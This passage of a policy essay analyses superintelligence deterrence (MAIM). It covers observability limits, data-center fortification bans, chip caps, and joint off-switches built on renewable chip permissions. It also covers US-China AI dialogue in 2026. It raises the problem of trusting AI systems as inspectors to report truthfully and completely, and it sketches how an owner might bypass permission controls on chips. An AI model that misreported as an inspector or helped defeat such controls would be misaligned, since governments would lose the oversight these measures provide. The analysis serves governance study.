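Jason Ross Arnold thinks observation is MAIM's main weakness. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), he argues that chips, computing power and data centers are the easiest things to watch but may be poor guides to progress, because better algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data could matter as much. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, surprised senior American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed much less money and infrastructure than competing American models.

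Arnold also doubts that intelligence agencies could keep up with rivals' progress. At least a dozen American laboratories were working on frontier models when he wrote, some at several sites, and a rival might understand a breakthrough only after it had happened. Spying could also raise tensions, because an agent who learns how far a project has advanced can also steal its secrets. A government might spread false information to make its project look less advanced.

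He warns that the United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake it for a race to superintelligence, and sabotage it. Or the United States might miss a new design and do nothing while China pulled ahead.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply to Arnold, as they did to RAND, that any race to superintelligence would bring the same dangers. But a government with a doctrine of sabotage would still be more likely to act on a mistake than one without.

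Arnold's objection is weaker against a ban on burying data centers than against MAIM as a whole, because satellites can show a cavern under construction even if nobody outside knows what will run there. But a ban could work and still leave the harder problem, which is that each side would be sure it could destroy the other's data centers but unsure whether it had any reason to. A government that is sure an attack would work may be less patient about checking whether an alarm is false.

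### Leaving valuable buildings open to attack

The United States and the Soviet Union gave up very little protection when they signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 1972, because neither could have stopped a full attack on its cities. A data center owner who gives up air defenses may lose effective protection, at least against a weaker enemy.

The owner's loss depends on the data center's location. Suppose that a serious attack by a weaker state would do $3 billion of damage to a large data center, and that air defenses would cost $50 million a year and prevent 80% of the expected damage.

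| Yearly chance of a serious attack by a weaker state | Expected damage per year, undefended | Yearly saving from air defense, after its cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $150 million | $70 million |
| 0.1% | $3 million | None, a loss of about $48 million |

An owner in the Gulf might be in roughly the situation shown in the first row, while an owner in Texas is probably closer to the second. A limit would therefore cost companies least on the territory of the great powers, where most frontier research is likely to take place. It would be hardest to accept in places like Abu Dhabi and Bahrain.

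Governments would still find such an agreement hard to defend politically. After Iran's strikes on Amazon's data centers, an American president would have to explain why a company may not protect its buildings against China, the country most able to destroy them. The president could answer that China would accept the same risk, but that argument would be hard to get across after an attack. Allowing fences, counter-drone guns and enough security to keep out terrorists would help, but a company would probably ask why the protection had to stop there.

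Golden Dome is a further obstacle. A national missile defense could cover a data center in Texas without any launchers nearby, so China would probably want any limit to include Golden Dome. The talks would then expand from data centers to restoring much of the ABM Treaty.

### Limiting the project instead of its defenses

States could instead let owners defend their buildings and try to restrain the work inside. Some of the measures that Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend alongside their ban on fortification might do this.

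Placing data centers far from cities does not help stop a well-defended project. It makes an attack less deadly and therefore easier to order. In the earlier model, suppose moving a data center away from a city reduces the rival's losses from attacking from 20 to 15 and the extra harm to the builder from 15 to 5. The builder would then go ahead and the rival would attack when q is between 0.15 and 0.7, rather than between 0.2 and 0.6. Attacks would become more likely, but the two countries would lose a total of 45 in each one instead of 60.

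A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), deliberately omits a requirement to build data centers in remote places. According to its notes, the parties could probably shut down a data center without much collateral damage, and many data centers are already near cities. The treaty relies more on having the parties move nearly all their AI chips into monitored facilities and confirm that the others have done the same. Centralizing the chips would also make them easier to disable if a country kept breaking the agreement.

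Centralization removes the protection that dispersal provides. In the earlier example, with five sites and a 90% chance of disabling each one, a developer had a 41% chance of keeping at least one. With everything at a single site, that chance is 10%. But if the site is under a mountain, its chips are easy to count and still hard to destroy. A site that holds much of a country's computing is also an unusually attractive target for terrorists and hostile neighbors, so its owner would have even more reason to want interceptors.

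Limits on the number of chips work better against a fortified project, since a bunker without enough chips can't do much. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* says stability depends on whether rivals can detect and answer a violation before the violator reaches a dangerous capability. It suggests that states could lengthen the time a violator needs by dismantling data centers and chip factories, much as the naval powers scrapped warships under a 1922 treaty. Suppose a violator needs six months with its present chips and its rivals need eight to notice and respond. If the violator had half as many chips and therefore needed twice as long, the rivals would have four months to spare. That would be enough time to cut off supplies or threaten something else instead of launching a missile strike. But better algorithms could shorten the violator's time again without any new chips.

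Inspectors would have to do much of the checking. According to the draft treaty's notes, verifying START I, a 1991 treaty on nuclear arms, took hundreds of on-site inspections in the first few years. Data centers hold commercial and military secrets, so Hendrycks and colleagues propose that AI systems inspect the code and commands on site and report only whether the work breaks the rules. They call this speculative, and Arnold objects to relying on tools that don't exist. Today's models may well be able to read the code, but it would be harder to convince both governments that the inspecting model's reports were truthful, that it leaked nothing and that it had seen everything. Even a perfect inspection would only tell a rival about a violation, which someone would still have to stop.

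### Joint off-switches

A joint off-switch might stop a superintelligence project without an explosion. Hendrycks and colleagues mention the idea only in passing, as a form of sabotage that states carry out together. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* uses "Off Switch" more broadly, for all the technology, laws and institutions that would let the world halt dangerous AI development. It also raises the question of what an acceptable version of "putting bombs under each other's data centers" would be.

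One possibility is a device that cuts the power, or chips that run only with permission. Much depends on who controls it.

| Who can stop the chips | If the builder starts to race | How a rival could misuse it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either government alone | The rival stops the project | It could shut down banks and hospitals without warning |
| Only both together | The builder refuses and carries on | It couldn't |
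| Chips stop unless both renew permission | The rival withholds permission and the chips stop when it runs out | It could refuse to renew, but the owner would have some warning |

Requiring chips to have renewable permission to run looks like the best compromise. Neither a bunker nor interceptors can replace an expired permission, so this off-switch works as well in a defended data center as in an ordinary building. However, the owner has the chips and can try to remove the controls. Suppose each permission lasts 30 days and the owner starts work on a bypass the day it receives the last one. If the bypass takes ten days, the chips never stop. If it takes a year, they sit idle for about eleven months, and inspectors or cameras may notice the tampering well before the bypass is finished.

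Joint off-switches could provide some of the delay that rivals now threaten to cause by sabotage, if engineers can make the switches hard enough to bypass. But anyone who hacked the permission system could shut down a large part of a country's economy.

Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the threat of sabotage to get owners to accept inspections, so the order of events matters. If owners protect their data centers well before inspections begin, rivals lose some of the leverage meant to bring inspectors in. Fortifying the data centers would matter much less if inspections and chip limits came first.

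### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Neither government appears to have publicly proposed a limit on defending data centers. Their talks so far concern accidents, misuse and human control.

After President Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, the American and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House calls the dialogue the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", and the Chinese government calls it the AI Dialogue. According to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), President Trump uses "super intelligence" as a replacement for the term AI, so the American name does not mean that the dialogue is specifically about superintelligence. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the dialogue would cover testing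 methods and a direct way to warn of serious incidents.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, the two leaders agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Taken literally, the agreement would rule out a system that launches sabotage automatically, but not sabotage that a person orders.

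In *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, Lonergan (2026) argues that the September measures are not arms control, because they have no verification or enforcement and don't restrain either country's AI development. She compares them to the Cold War's confidence-building measures, which were voluntary steps to reduce secrecy and the risk of accidental escalation.

Outside experts have gone further, in ways that could conflict with MAIM. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals by Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University, which neither government has publicly endorsed. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would add protections for energy, finance and healthcare.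 If those protections covered the power plants that supply data centers, a saboteur would lose one of the few ways to stop a fortified project without missiles.

China's foreign ministry assigns AI to its arms control department, which also handles nuclear weapons, while in Washington several agencies divide the work. China insists that AI safety should not become a pretext for technological barriers, so it might see a cap on chips as an American attempt to preserve a lead.

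The incident channel could still help keep accidents from being mistaken for sabotage, a risk that MAIM creates. If a data center burned down by accident, a rival government could use the channel to say that it was not involved, but only if someone answered. Chinese officials refused American calls after a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023, and Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University writes that China's leaders may need days to settle on a response before anyone below them is willing to talk.
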